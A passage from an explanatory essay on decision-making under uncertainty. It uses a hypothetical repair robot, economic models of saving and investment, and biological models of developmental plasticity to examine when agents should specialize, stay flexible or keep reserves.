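About 62 percent of such robots would convert after only two cues, because the two agreed, and another 23 percent would convert after four. About one in fifty would still be undecided after eight, despite learning in the same way as the others. One in ten of the robots that convert on a lead of two would permanently convert to the wrong kind, even though the building never changed.

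The threshold falls if the robot can undo its conversion. If it will learn the truth after one period and can then switch at a cost k, it should specialize at once when p exceeds (7 + k)/(10 + k). When switching is free, the threshold is 0.70 again, because converting no longer rules out any later choice. The threshold is 0.75 at k = 2 and 0.80 at k = 5. Permanent specialization with one later period is equivalent to a switching cost of 10, which is everything the robot could still earn.

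All of this assumes that generality reduces what an agent earns in each period. In *A Bayesian Account of Generalist and Specialist Formation*, a simulated agent trained where the reward was always on the left came to favour the two courses of action that led left. Generalists could cope with a new environment but did not match a specialist's performance in a particular one. If the repair robot also earned 10 as a generalist, it would never have a reason to specialize, however well it knew the building.

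### Better news does not always favour flexibility

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that expecting better information is a reason to keep more options open in some decisions but not in others. In his model, an agent decides, receives information, decides again, and only then learns the truth. He held the agent's initial uncertainty constant and varied how informative the information between the two decisions was. One source of information counts as better than another if every possible user would be at least as well off with it.

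The natural view is right for an all-or-nothing choice. If one action in the first period fixes everything afterwards, information has value only to an agent that has not taken that action, so better information can only discourage the agent from taking it. The repair robot's permanent conversion is a choice of this kind.

Epstein found the same for one kind of gradual choice, in which a planner can turn farmland into highway but not back again. The better the information that will arrive, the less the planner should pave now. But better information doesn't change today's decision if it only distinguishes between messages that would both lead the planner to pave more later. Graham-Tomasi reaches the same conclusion for resource use in general, where quasi-option value is positive only if some of the possible news would make the planner regret having used so much and some would not.

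The effect of better information on saving is less clear. Spending is irreversible, so a person who will soon know more about investment returns has a reason to spend less and keep more. Epstein found that better information also gives the person a reason to spend more today, because it makes them better off later for any given amount saved. In his model, better information raises first-period saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, lowers it if relative risk aversion is above 1, and has no effect at 1.

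The effect can be small. Suppose a person has 100 to spend over three periods, and savings keep their value until the second period, then either double or halve with equal chances. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the person saves 67.9 in the first period if the return stays unknown until the end, and 67.6 if it becomes known before the second decision. With a relative risk aversion of one half, the figures are 68.0 and 68.6. Information matters much less here than for the robot, partly because the person can save a little more or less instead of committing everything at once.

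Epstein's last case is a firm that orders machines first and hires workers later, after learning more about the price of its product. If workers can easily replace machines, expecting better information leads the firm to order fewer machines, because it can respond to good news by hiring. If workers can do little without machines, the firm can only respond to good news if it already has them, so expecting better information leads it to order more. Staying flexible may therefore mean buying surplus capacity before knowing whether there will be a use for it.

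Epstein also warned against treating lower initial uncertainty and earlier information as the same thing. They have opposite effects on a firm that will learn the price before it hires. If greater initial uncertainty leads the firm to order more machines, so does the prospect of better information. But a saver with relative risk aversion above one half responds to lower initial uncertainty and earlier information in the same direction. An observer who knows only that an agent has become less uncertain cannot tell whether it should hold more or less surplus capability.

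Other work on investment also gives mixed results. The economist Caballero contrasts two sets of results for firms that are not averse to risk. When a competitive firm can expand and contract at similar cost, and its profits rise more from a high price than they fall from a low one, greater price uncertainty raises investment. Studies that model firms unable to reverse their investments have found that uncertainty lowers investment. The effect depends heavily on how hard the decision is to reverse, as with the robot's switching cost.

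Sometimes an agent can learn only by acting. In an example Graham-Tomasi takes from earlier work by Miller and Lad, finding out how much oil lies under a wilderness requires some development. If the robot could discover what machinery it faced only by converting, it would learn nothing by waiting, and the threshold would return to 0.70. If it could also undo the conversion for free, it should convert even at 50 percent confidence. With one later period, it would earn 5 on average and then 10, for a total of 15, while a generalist that learned nothing would earn 14. An unfamiliar environment can then be a reason to try a specialization early.

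### Organisms that learn while they develop

Biologists have studied a version of the robot's problem in which the agent builds its specialization piece by piece. A young animal may need armour if predators are common, or ornaments to attract mates if predators are rare, and it has limited time to grow either. Its capacity to adjust to experience is called plasticity. A sensitive period is a time when experience has more effect than at other times, and a critical period is one after which plasticity falls to zero.

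*Balancing sampling and specialization* (Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2011) models an organism whose environment stays the same throughout development. The organism does not know which environment it is in, but it can sample cues to find out. Sampling takes time away from growth, so an organism that samples for longer has less time to specialize. Where sampling is worthwhile, the organism samples first and then specializes. *Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* (Fawcett and Frankenhuis, 2015) explains why individuals should specialize at different times. Those whose early cues agree become confident sooner and lose plasticity sooner, while those whose cues conflict remain uncertain and delay. In the 2011 model, some organisms also develop the wrong specialization even though their environment never changes, the same mistake made by the robots that followed two misleading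 cues.

Fawcett and Frankenhuis stress that plasticity is worth having only if an organism in an uncertain environment also receives cues that reduce the uncertainty. They describe a field study of soapberry bugs by Carroll and Corneli that fits the general theory. In Oklahoma, the ratio of males to females varies unpredictably between generations, and males adjust how much they guard their mates to the ratio they have encountered. In Florida, the ratio is more stable. Males there guard a fixed amount, which does them no harm while the ratio is stable, but they did not adjust even when the researchers exposed them to varying ratios in a laboratory.

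The timing of information matters as well as its amount. In *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021) modeled 20 periods of development in a stable environment. The reliability of cues changed between 55 and 95 percent during development, with the same average in each version of the model. Plasticity peaked later in development only when cues became more reliable. When cues became less reliable, organisms were most plastic at the start. An organism that expects good information later has a reason to leave more of its growth undecided until then, much as the robot does when it expects a certain report.

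### Switching environments and long adulthoods

In a stable environment, plasticity can fall to zero because an organism can learn all it needs to know. In *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022) modeled an environment that switches between two states, for example one rich in seeds and one rich in fruit. The chance of a switch ranged from 10 to 45 percent per period. Development lasted 10 periods, and in each the organism received a free cue that was 55, 75 or 95 percent reliable. It could then add one increment of specialization for either seeds or fruit, or wait. It could later specialize for the other food but could not undo earlier increments.

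Adulthood then lasted 1, 5 or 20 periods. The environment kept switching, but adults could no longer adjust. In the main version, each increment that matched the current state raised an adult's reproductive success, and each mismatched increment lowered it by the same amount. The researchers computed the best policy for each combination of conditions. To measure plasticity, they simulated pairs of clones that received identical cues up to a given age and opposite cues afterwards, then compared the resulting adults.

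Whenever the best policy used cues, organisms stayed plastic until the end of development. Old cues are less informative about the present because the environment may have switched since, so a new cue is always useful. Faster switching generally left organisms more plastic at the end of development, and they relied most on the last cues before adulthood. In some conditions with rare switches, plasticity peaked at the start or halfway through development, then declined without disappearing.

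The organisms in this model lost no fitness by maintaining plasticity, the ability to read cues and adjust to them, although building for the wrong state still did harm. If maintaining plasticity did reduce fitness, an organism could reach a point where the last small adjustments gained less fitness than maintaining plasticity lost, and Walasek and colleagues cite earlier work in which constant readjustment did more harm than good. Their result shows that new information stays valuable in a switching environment, but not that an agent should always maintain the ability to use it. The organisms also behave as if they know how often the environment switches and how reliable the cues are, because their ancestors evolved under the same conditions, whereas a newly built robot would have to learn both.

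The best policy ignored cues altogether when one state was more common than the other and either the cues were only 55 percent reliable or adulthood lasted 20 periods. When cues are poor, the organism has little reason to prepare for the less common state.

Suppose a seed-rich environment turns fruit-rich with probability 0.1 per period, and a fruit-rich one turns seed-rich with probability 0.2, so the environment is seed-rich two-thirds of the time. An organism that knows it will begin adulthood in a fruit-rich environment can expect the following.

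| Length of adulthood | Expected periods of fruit | Better specialization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 1.0 | Fruit |
| 5 periods | 3.5 | Fruit |
| 20 periods | 8.9 | Seeds |

If adulthood lasts more than 13 periods, the organism should specialize for seeds even though it knows that there are none around at the start, because its perfect knowledge of present conditions goes out of date while its knowledge of the averages stays useful. A long future therefore favours specializing for average conditions if the agent has to commit in advance. If the two states are equally common, the averages favour neither. The state that is likelier at the start of adulthood then stays at least slightly likelier throughout, so the organism should follow its cues however long it expects to live.

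The biologists Ratikainen and Kokko reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their model, long life favours plasticity and plasticity favours long life. Walasek and colleagues explain the difference by noting that adults in Ratikainen and Kokko's model can keep adjusting, so they don't have to settle for a body that suits average conditions. In the seed and fruit example, an adult fixed for seeds is well matched in two periods out of three on average. An adult that could readjust instantly and without error would be well matched in every period, so it would gain one matched period for every three it lives. If having the ability to readjust sets an animal back by a fixed amount, a long-lived animal makes up for it more easily than a short-lived one.

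Longevity can therefore favour either plasticity or early commitment, depending on whether adjustment remains possible later. Comparisons between species are inconclusive because plasticity goes with longer lifespans in some groups of animals and shorter ones in others. Walasek and colleagues suggest testing whether the malleability of adults explains the difference. For a robot, the corresponding distinction is between a one-time rebuild at the factory and tools it can exchange on site.

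### Undoing a specialization in a stable environment

Biologists had generally attributed reversible traits to environmental change. Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis (2025), in *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments*, asked whether the ability to dismantle a specialization could be useful even in a stable environment. They again used two possible environmental states and cues of 55, 75 or 95 percent reliability. The organism started 50, 70 or 90 percent sure of one state, and development lasted 5, 10 or 20 periods. In each period, the organism could build towards either specialization, dismantle earlier work on either, or wait. In one version it could remove one increment at a time, and in another all its work on a specialization at once.

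Dismantling was often part of the best policy, because an organism that builds while it learns will sometimes build the wrong thing. It was less common when the organism started with better knowledge or received more reliable cues. But when the organism began with a clear expectation, dismantling was most common with cues that were 75 percent reliable. With weaker cues, the organism had too little reason to depart from its expectation, and with the strongest cues, it had few mistakes to correct.

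The ability to dismantle specialization brought a modest benefit. When right and wrong increments counted equally, organisms that could remove one increment at a time did about as well as organisms that could remove none, because dismantling took time away from building. Removing everything at once gave a small advantage. Both kinds of dismantling helped more when a few wrong increments did more harm than a few right ones did good, and many organisms in that case ended development with no specialization. Cues affected dismantling most in the middle of development. When cues were informative, this plasticity then declined to zero, unlike plasticity in the switching environment, because an organism that has identified a permanent state has no further mistakes to find.

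## Why uncertainty can persist however long an agent learns

Unlike organisms in a stable environment, an agent may never learn all it needs to know. The environment may keep changing, or it may provide too little evidence about the rare events that matter most. New kinds of situation may also keep arising, possibly including some the agent could not have listed in advance.

### A quantity that keeps moving

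When the repair robot's average weekly use of sealant was fixed, its uncertainty about that average shrank towards zero. Suppose instead that the average takes a random step up or down every week, with variance q, while each week's actual use still scatters around the current average with variance r. Let P be the variance of the robot's error about the average at the start of a week. Observing that week's use reduces the variance to Pr/(P + r), and the next step adds q. The robot's uncertainty stops falling when these two effects cancel out:

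Pr/(P + r) + q = P.

Solving for P gives

P = (q + √(q² + 4qr))/2.

With r = 100 and q = 1, P is about 10.5. In a steady building, the variance after n weeks would be 100/n, so the robot knows the average about as well as it would after fewer than ten weeks in such a building. The variance is down to 10.9 after 20 weeks, but it never falls below about 10.5. The robot's best estimate gives the latest week a weight of 9.5 percent, and an observation loses half its influence in about seven weeks. After ten years, the robot has 520 weeks of records, but most of them describe averages that no longer apply.

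The table shows how this changes a reserve of two standard deviations. The forecast variance is r + P because next week's use is also noisy.

| Typical weekly step in the average | Lasting variance P | Equivalent observations in a steady building | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No limit | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 99.5 | 20.1 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 21.0 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 1.6 | 25.6 |
| 10 | 161.8 | 0.6 | 32.4 |

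Slow drift keeps the robot permanently uncertain but hardly changes the reserve it needs for the week ahead, because most of the uncertainty about that week already came from noise. Drift matters much more when its steps are as large as the noise. The robot then always needs 32.4 units, more than the 28.3 it needed after a single week in a steady building. Drift also matters more for forecasts many weeks ahead, because the steps add up.

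The formula assumes that steps have no tendency to reverse. If the building's use returns to a long-run level after busy spells, the robot can learn that level and how far use usually strays from it. It still can't predict next month's average exactly, but it knows the likely range.

Lasting uncertainty can also come from the agent's memory. Xu (2018) and a co-author modelled an investor who learns about economic growth but gradually forgets old data, at a rate based on evidence of how people's lifetime experiences shape their expectations. The investor never finishes learning about the growth process, even though that process never changes. A robot that keeps a complete log doesn't forget, but if it wrongly believes that the building keeps changing, it will discount its old records and remain uncertain too.

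### Not knowing how large the shocks are

A robot that had to estimate its own noise needed a larger reserve at first than one that already knew it, but the difference faded. The robot only had to keep the chance of a shortage low, whereas a saver also cares how bad the shortage would be. In the usual models, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the difference may never fade for such a saver.

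The economist Martin Weitzman made this argument about investors who do not know how variable economic growth is. Suppose consumption grows by a random amount g, measured in logarithms, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance V. With relative risk aversion γ, an extra unit of consumption after growth g is worth e^(−γg), taking its value today as 1. If the saver knows μ and V, the average of this value is

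e^(−γμ + γ²V/2),

which is finite. If the saver has to estimate V from n observations, and starts with no information about it, the forecast follows Student's t-distribution instead. Under a normal distribution, the probability of a crash falls faster than the value of an extra unit rises as the crash gets deeper. Under a t-distribution, the probability falls only as a power of the crash's depth, while the value of an extra unit still rises exponentially. Their product eventually grows without limit, so the average is infinite. This holds for every finite n. A saver with a thousand years of data would still, on paper, give up almost everything today to have one safe unit tomorrow.

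*Subjective Expectations and Asset-Return Puzzles* (Weitzman 2007) concluded that learning about such parameters inevitably leaves the forecast with permanently thicker tails, and that the consequences for savers depend heavily on their initial beliefs even if the data are endless. *A Unified Bayesian Theory of Equity "Puzzles"* (Weitzman 2005) had avoided the infinity by capping the variance that people consider possible, and used the cap to explain some puzzling facts about financial markets.

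One of these is the low interest rate on safe savings. In his model, that rate equals 2 percent for impatience, plus 4 percent because people expect to be richer later, minus a precautionary term of ½γ²V, where γ is risk aversion and V is the variance of growth. If risk aversion is 2 and annual growth has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, as in the historical record, the precautionary term is only 0.08 percent. The predicted rate is then about 5.9 percent, but the actual rate has been about 1 percent. If people instead act as though growth had a standard deviation of 17 points, as stock returns do, the term rises to 5.8 percent and the predicted rate falls to 0.2 percent. The same assumption explains most of the 6-point gap between returns on shares and on safe assets. As the cap on variance rises, the precautionary term grows without limit.

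Data do not settle the matter. Under any fixed cap, a long enough record brings the precautionary term down to its ordinary size, but a high enough cap can make that term arbitrarily large, however long the record is. Weitzman inferred the cap from market prices, so he had no independent reason to think that people hold the beliefs it implies.

*Do subjective expectations explain asset pricing puzzles?* (Bakshi and Skoulakis, 2010) builds a version of the model with realistic initial beliefs about volatility. All the quantities stay finite, and only implausible amounts of uncertainty can explain the historical returns. The paper also finds that the implausible and realistic beliefs imply almost identical chances of an economic disaster but opposite things about prices. Two savers could therefore agree about the risk of any crash they are likely to see and still disagree completely about how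 much to save.

The arithmetic behind the infinity supports Bakshi and Skoulakis. With a hundred yearly observations and a risk aversion of 2, deeper crashes contribute less and less to the average until consumption has fallen by a factor of about 10²², and beyond that point their contributions start to rise. For a saver with this record and no other information, Weitzman's formula brings the interest rate down to roughly its actual level only if the cap allows a standard deviation of about 18 in log growth. Consumption would then be multiplied or divided by tens of millions in an ordinary year.

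The thick tail is real but only weakly justifies a large reserve. It also has little effect on an agent whose losses are limited. If the worst that can happen to the robot is that its owner scraps it, the loss from running out of sealant can never exceed the robot's value. As the record grows, the robot's best reserve then falls towards the level that would be best if the noise were known.

### Rare events

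An agent learns the size of ordinary shocks fairly quickly, because every period supplies evidence, but it gets evidence about depressions only during one. *Parameter Learning in General Equilibrium* (Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer, 2013) models an economy with one four-year depression per century on average. People in this economy can see whether they are in a depression, but have to estimate how likely each state is to continue.

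A century of quarterly data contains only about 15 quarters of depression. The true chance that a depression ends in any given quarter is 6.25 percent, but the standard deviation of people's estimate is still about 6 percentage points after a century of learning and 3.5 points after three centuries. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues cite work by Barro, Nakamura, Steinsson and Ursúa that used a long record of actual data from many countries and still could not determine whether the average disaster lasts four and a half years or nine.

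They then simulated the century that follows a long period of learning. A low return on safe savings indicates strong precautionary demand.

| Learning before the simulated century | Return on safe savings | Extra return on shares |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.9% | 5.7% |
| 200 years | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| 300 years | 1.8% | 4.3% |
| People know the true chances | 3.0% | 1.1% |

After 300 years, precautionary demand is still well above what it would be if people knew the truth. The uncertainty shrinks, but so slowly that most agents would die before it disappeared.

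In another case, people are unsure whether growth is independent from year to year or has a small, lasting component that makes good and bad times persist. Growth is in fact independent, but they start out thinking the two equally likely. After a century, they still give the wrong model a 17 percent probability on average. Their doubt affects prices until that probability falls below 0.01 percent, which takes about 800 years.

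These effects depend on the people in the model having an unusual preference for finding out early how the distant future will turn out, even if they can do nothing about it. Any news that changes their long-run expectations therefore affects them strongly at once. With standard preferences, Collin-Dufresne and colleagues found that uncertainty about which of the two models was right did not change the compensation people demand for risk. When people were instead unsure about the variance of shocks, the effect soon became very small even with the unusual preferences, which agrees with Bakshi and Skoulakis.

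An agent could shorten the wait by pooling records with others. A hundred repair robots in similar buildings collect a century of flood data in a year. Pooling helps less if one storm floods all their basements, since they then have a hundred reports of a single event.

### Situations the agent has not met before

So far the agent has known what might happen and has been unsure only of the amounts or the chances. A robot may also meet a kind of fault that appears nowhere in its log. It can estimate the chance of this from the log itself, using a method that Alan Turing devised during wartime codebreaking and his colleague I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is

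number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations.

This works because any repair in the log can be removed and treated as the next one to arrive. It would be a new kind exactly when no other repair in the log matches it. If 24 of the robot's 200 repairs are the only ones of their kind, the robot should put the chance that its next repair is a new kind at about 12 percent.

How this chance changes with experience depends on how many kinds there are. Under Heaps' law, which information retrieval researchers use for the number of distinct words in a text, new kinds never run out. The number of kinds seen grows as a power of the number of observations n, often with an exponent near one half. If the robot meets √n kinds of fault in n repairs, it has seen 10 kinds after 100 repairs and 100 after 10,000. The chance that the next fault is of a new kind is the slope of this curve, 1/(2√n),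 which falls from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. But over the next n repairs, as many as it has already done, the robot should expect √(2n) − √n new kinds, which rises from about 4 to 41.

For comparison, one other building has only 60 kinds of fault, all equally common. In another, the chance that the next fault is of a new kind after n repairs is 10/(10 + n), so the number of kinds seen grows roughly as the logarithm of n.

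| How kinds of fault accumulate | Chance the next is new, after 100 repairs | After 10,000 repairs | New kinds expected over an equally long future, after 100 repairs | After 10,000 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 kinds in all | 19% | Almost 0 | 9.1 | Almost 0 |
| Logarithmic growth | 9% | 0.1% | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Square-root growth | 5% | 0.5% | 4.1 | 41 |

The building that seems most surprising in the early weeks eventually runs out of surprises, while the one that seems most predictable keeps producing them. A robot that judged its long-run need for versatility by its first hundred repairs would therefore rank the three buildings in reverse order. It should instead track how many kinds it has seen only once. In the 60-kind building these soon disappear, but under square-root growth they stay at about half of all kinds seen so far.

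Novelty favours general capabilities much more than specialised ones. Suppose, as before, that a tool is worth carrying if it has at least a 2 percent chance of being useful in a given week. The robot does ten repairs a week in the building with square-root growth. It can expect a new kind of fault about every two weeks after 100 repairs, and about every twenty weeks after 10,000. A special tool that handles only one in twenty new kinds has a 2.5 percent weekly chance of being useful after 100 repairs, so it is worth carrying then, but after 10,000 the chance is only 0.25 percent. A general tool that handles any new fault still has a 5 percent chance after 10,000 repairs, and remains worth carrying until about 62,500 repairs, or 120 years. Step 4 of the persistence argument relies on this advantage of general resources. The advantage doesn't apply if the robot's ordinary tools already cope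 with the new faults, however many there are.

### Possibilities the agent has not conceived of

A Good–Turing estimate gives the chance of meeting something new, but not what it will be or how much harm it will do. A standard Bayesian agent has a further problem, because it must assign every possibility a probability in advance and can't do this for one it has never thought of. If it assigns all the probability to the possibilities on its list, no evidence can shift any probability to something outside the list.

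The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø worked out how a rational agent might handle additions to the list. In *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), the agent always believes that its current list is complete, even though it has been wrong before, so it has no reason to prepare for anything else. *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) adds an entry, "none of the above", to which the agent can attach a probability and a value.

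Suppose the robot knows two ways to seal a pump and two possible results, "fixed" and "still leaking". A full description of the situation gives the result of each method, so there are four possibilities. Adding "none of the above" as a third result makes nine possibilities, and the robot can't fully describe five of them. If it then discovers that sealing a pump can crack the pipe next to it, that becomes a fourth result and there are sixteen possibilities. The robot can now fully describe nine of them, up from four, but the number it can't fully describe has also risen, from five to seven.

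These counts are not probabilities. In Karni and Vierø's theory, a discovery reduces the probabilities of the old possibilities in proportion, so their relative odds stay the same. Say the robot gave "fixed" 80 percent, "still leaking" 16 percent and "none of the above" 4 percent. After seeing a cracked pipe, it might give these 75, 15 and 4 percent, with 6 percent for cracking. But it might also conclude that it understands pumps less well than it thought, and give them 70, 14 and 10 percent, again with 6 percent for cracking. In both cases, "fixed" is still five times as likely as "still leaking".

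In the theory, an agent's sense of its ignorance can shrink, grow or stay the same as it learns. Karni and Vierø contrast geographical exploration, where each newly mapped region left fewer to find, with the discovery of atoms, relativity and the structure of DNA, which answered old questions and raised many more. An agent might be able to infer from its history which of these its environment is more like, though a short history would be poor evidence.

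Awareness of unawareness may lead an agent to hold a reserve, depending on what it expects the unknown to be like. If the agent mainly fears the unknown, it will act more cautiously when it thinks a discovery is likely, but if it expects discoveries to be pleasant, it could well act less cautiously. The theory can represent both attitudes but can't determine which is reasonable, since by definition the agent has no data on the value of things it hasn't yet imagined.

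*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the approach to many periods. The agent cannot make a complete plan now and follow it, because a discovery may change its preferences as well as its beliefs. It therefore makes the best plan it can describe, using estimates of what it will want later, and revises the plan when its awareness grows. In Vierø's application to financial markets, prices and expectations fluctuate more than they would if nothing new could be discovered. An agent that may make such discoveries seems to have a reason to keep its options open, much as Jones and Ostroy's agents valued flexibility more when they expected their beliefs to change. But Vierø does not say, in either of her approaches, how much an agent should give up for those options.

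### Chances that experience does not reveal

Economists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty in which an agent can't settle on a single probability for each outcome. In a 2007 paper on learning under ambiguity, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed that experience need not remove it. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues explain that, unlike a Bayesian learner, the agent starts with a set of possible beliefs and gives more weight to the pessimistic ones when it forecasts.

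A supplier sends the robot a box of 100 seals every week. At least 60 are good and at least 20 are faulty. The supplier picks the other 20 in a way that the robot doesn't understand and that may differ from week to week. The robot can't tell whether a seal is good until it has fitted it. After a thousand boxes, it knows that 70 percent of past seals were good. If it assumes that the supplier's choice follows a stable pattern, 70 percent is a good forecast for the next box. Without that assumption, it can say only that between 60 and 80 percent will be good, as it could after the first box.

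If the robot needs 12 good seals on average and plans for the worst case, it carries 20 seals, compared with 17 at the past average and 15 in the best case. However many boxes arrive, it keeps carrying the three seals beyond the 17. Learning still helps with whatever is fixed, so a robot that doesn't know the supplier's guarantee could gradually learn the range, but not where in that range the next box will fall.

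Whether the uncertainty persists here depends on the chosen way of reasoning. A Bayesian robot facing the same boxes would assign probabilities to the supplier's possible methods and learn from the results. It would carry fewer seals, but might run short if the supplier changed its habits. Carrying the three extra seals protects the robot against such a change, even though a thousand boxes have given no sign of one.

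### When experience makes an agent less sure

An agent's familiarity with its environment grows unevenly and sometimes falls. Suppose the robot has seen 21 weeks of sealant use with a standard deviation of 10 units, so it holds a reserve of 21.8 units. In the 22nd week, use is 50 units above the average. The estimated standard deviation rises to 14.5, and the robot now needs a reserve of 31.4 units to stay equally safe, the same reserve it needed after five weeks.

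If an agent estimates a fixed quantity and updates by Bayes' rule, its expected uncertainty after the next observation is never greater than its current uncertainty. A single observation can still raise its uncertainty, as the 22nd week did and as the start of a recession did for Ma and Zhang's household. The limit on expected uncertainty does not apply when the quantity itself has changed, or when a discovery adds possibilities the agent had not considered.

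Rare events have especially lasting effects. Kozlowski, Veldkamp and Venkateswaran modelled people who estimate the distribution of economic shocks from past data, without assuming its shape. In their model, output stays low long after an extreme event has ended. A simple count shows how this can happen. If the robot has seen no floods in 99 weeks and then sees one, its observed flood rate rises from zero to 1 percent. After another 100 dry weeks, the rate is still 0.5 percent. The robot's reason to keep a pump therefore weakens only gradually as dry weeks accumulate, even if the basement dried within days.

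Collin-Dufresne and colleagues gave the people in their depression model the actual sequence of good and bad times in the United States from 1911 to 2010. Their confidence that good times would continue grew slowly until 1929, then dropped sharply. The extra return they required on shares rose above 40 percent a year at the start of the Depression, compared with 18 percent for people who knew the true chances. It then fell as they learned how long the Depression was lasting. Someone who watched these investors only in the 1920s would have seen their caution fade and might have expected it to keep fading.

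### A constant reserve

The persistence argument goes too far, because persistent uncertainty justifies keeping a reserve but not steadily adding to it. In the drifting building with a typical step of 1, the robot should hold about 21 units both after thirty weeks and after ten years. If it added one unit a year anyway, it would have 31 units after ten years, and the chance of needing the last one in a given week would be about 0.16 percent. If a shortage loses 44 times as much as carrying a unit does, a unit is worth keeping only if the chance of needing it is at least about 2.3 percent. The last unit would therefore return about a fourteenth of what is lost by carrying it.

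Keeping a reserve at a constant size can still require a lot of buying. The robot has to replace the sealant it uses and, when the owner installs new machines, exchange old spare parts for new ones. An observer who counted only purchases could mistake this for accumulation.

Under square-root growth, the number of new kinds of fault that the robot should expect over its next 100 repairs also falls, from 4 after 100 repairs to one half after 10,000. The earlier figures rose from 4 to 41 because they counted new kinds over a future as long as the past, which was a hundred times longer after 10,000 repairs than after 100.

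## How a longer horizon changes the size of a reserve

Most of the reserves discussed so far only had to last a week. An agent with a long horizon may need a reserve that lasts for years, and its errors can add up over that time.

### Ignorance adds up faster than noise

Suppose the repair robot will receive no more sealant, so it has to set aside enough for the next H weeks. The formula for the wait for a delivery applies again, with H in place of the lead time. If weekly use has a standard deviation of s and the robot has n weeks of records, the variance of its total need is

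Hs²(1 + H/n).

The H/n term comes from the error in the estimated average, which repeats every week. With s = 10 and H = 25, the standard deviation of total need is 70.7 units if the robot has 25 weeks of records, 55.9 if it has 100, and 50 if it knows the average exactly. With 25 weeks of records, not knowing the average exactly adds 2 percent to the reserve for one week, 41 percent for 25 weeks, and 127 percent for two years.

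Experience and horizon can also change together. On a job that ends after 100 weeks, the robot's horizon shrinks as its records grow. The factor 1 + H/n is 4 after 25 weeks, 2 after 50 and 1.33 after 75, so the robot can give up its reserve quickly. If the owner instead keeps extending the robot's projects so that H always equals n, the factor stays at 2, because ignorance contributes as much variance as noise does.

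Investors face the same problem with shares. Pastor and Stambaugh (2009), in *Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, first consider an investor who knows that the average return is fixed but not what it is. Even with 206 years of US data, this investor faces 24 percent more variance per year over a 50-year horizon than someone who knows the average. With only 50 years of data, the investor would face twice as much variance as that person.

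Pastor and Stambaugh's full model adds a tendency for good years to follow bad ones, which lowers long-run risk. It also adds an expected return that changes over time and can't be observed directly, which raises long-run risk. On balance, variance per year is at least 30 percent higher over 50 years than over one. Historical returns have varied less per year over long periods than over short ones, but that record doesn't reflect investors' doubt about whether the future average will resemble the past one. When Pastor and Stambaugh included this doubt, investors saving for a distant date preferred to hold substantially less in shares than those with shorter horizons, both at the start and at the end.

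### The reserve for each week

A longer horizon increases the total reserve but can reduce the reserve per week. The table shows a reserve of two standard deviations divided by the number of weeks it must last. The last column uses the drifting building from before, where the average typically moves by 1 unit a week and the robot has already learned all it can.

| Weeks the reserve must last | Steady average, known exactly | Steady average, estimated from 25 weeks | Drifting average |
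|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 21.0 |
| 25 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 37.1 |

If the robot knows the average, noise cancels out over time and the weekly figure approaches zero, although the total still rises from 20 units to 632. If it has only 25 weeks of records, the weekly figure never falls below 4 units, because its estimate of the average could be off by 4 units every week.

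In the drifting building, the weekly figure is lowest for a horizon of about 17 weeks and rises for longer ones. The variance of the robot's error in predicting the average h weeks ahead is P + (h − 1)q, where P is the lasting variance of 10.5 and q is the variance of a weekly step, here 1. The variance is about 110 at 100 weeks and 1,010 at 1,000 weeks. Longer records cannot reduce it, because most of the steps have yet to happen. If use tended to return to a long-run level, the variance would level off as the horizon grew.

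*Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty* (Chamberlain and Wilson, 2000) recounts earlier work that found the same averaging in models of saving. In 1976 Menahem Yaari studied a saver who does not discount the future, earns no interest and draws an independent random income each period. As the horizon lengthens, the saver's best consumption in each period approaches average income, so the risk to consumption disappears. Jack Schechtman reached a similar result for a saver who cannot borrow, and showed that this saver's reserve of wealth grows without limit even as consumption becomes safer.

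### Savers who accumulate without limit

Chamberlain and Wilson studied savers who live for ever, discount the future and earn interest. Let R be 1 plus the interest rate, so that R is 1.05 at 5 percent, and let β again be the discount factor. If βR = 1, interest exactly makes up for the saver's impatience. They found three outcomes when the saver is at least this patient:

| Patience | Income | What happens to consumption |
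|---|---|---|
| βR above 1 | Certain or random | Grows without limit |
| βR equal to 1 | Certain | Generally settles at a finite level |
| βR equal to 1 | Random enough | Grows without limit |

With certain income and βR = 1, a saver who earns 100 in every period simply spends 100 and saves nothing. Adding noise makes the same saver accumulate for ever. The proof works as follows:

1. The saver could keep one more unit of wealth until the next period, when it would have grown to R units. What a unit is worth today is therefore at least βR times what it will be worth next period, on average.
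2. With βR = 1, the value of a unit next period is therefore, on average, no higher than its value today. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a supermartingale.
3. The value of a unit cannot fall below zero. The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that a supermartingale with such a floor settles at a finite limit with probability 1.
4. Suppose this limit is above zero. Consumption would then settle at a constant level too, because the saver spends up to the point where an extra unit spent is worth as much as an extra unit kept.
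5. Income stays random, however, and with constant consumption every run of good or bad luck goes into wealth. Wealth then either falls too low to pay for that consumption or grows so large that holding consumption constant makes no sense.
6. The limit must therefore be zero. One more unit is worth nothing only to someone whose consumption has grown without limit.

If βR is above 1, steps 1 to 3 are enough to show that the value of a unit shrinks to zero, even if income is certain. This is because the product of that value and (βR)ᵗ, where t is the number of periods so far, settles at a finite limit while (βR)ᵗ grows without bound.

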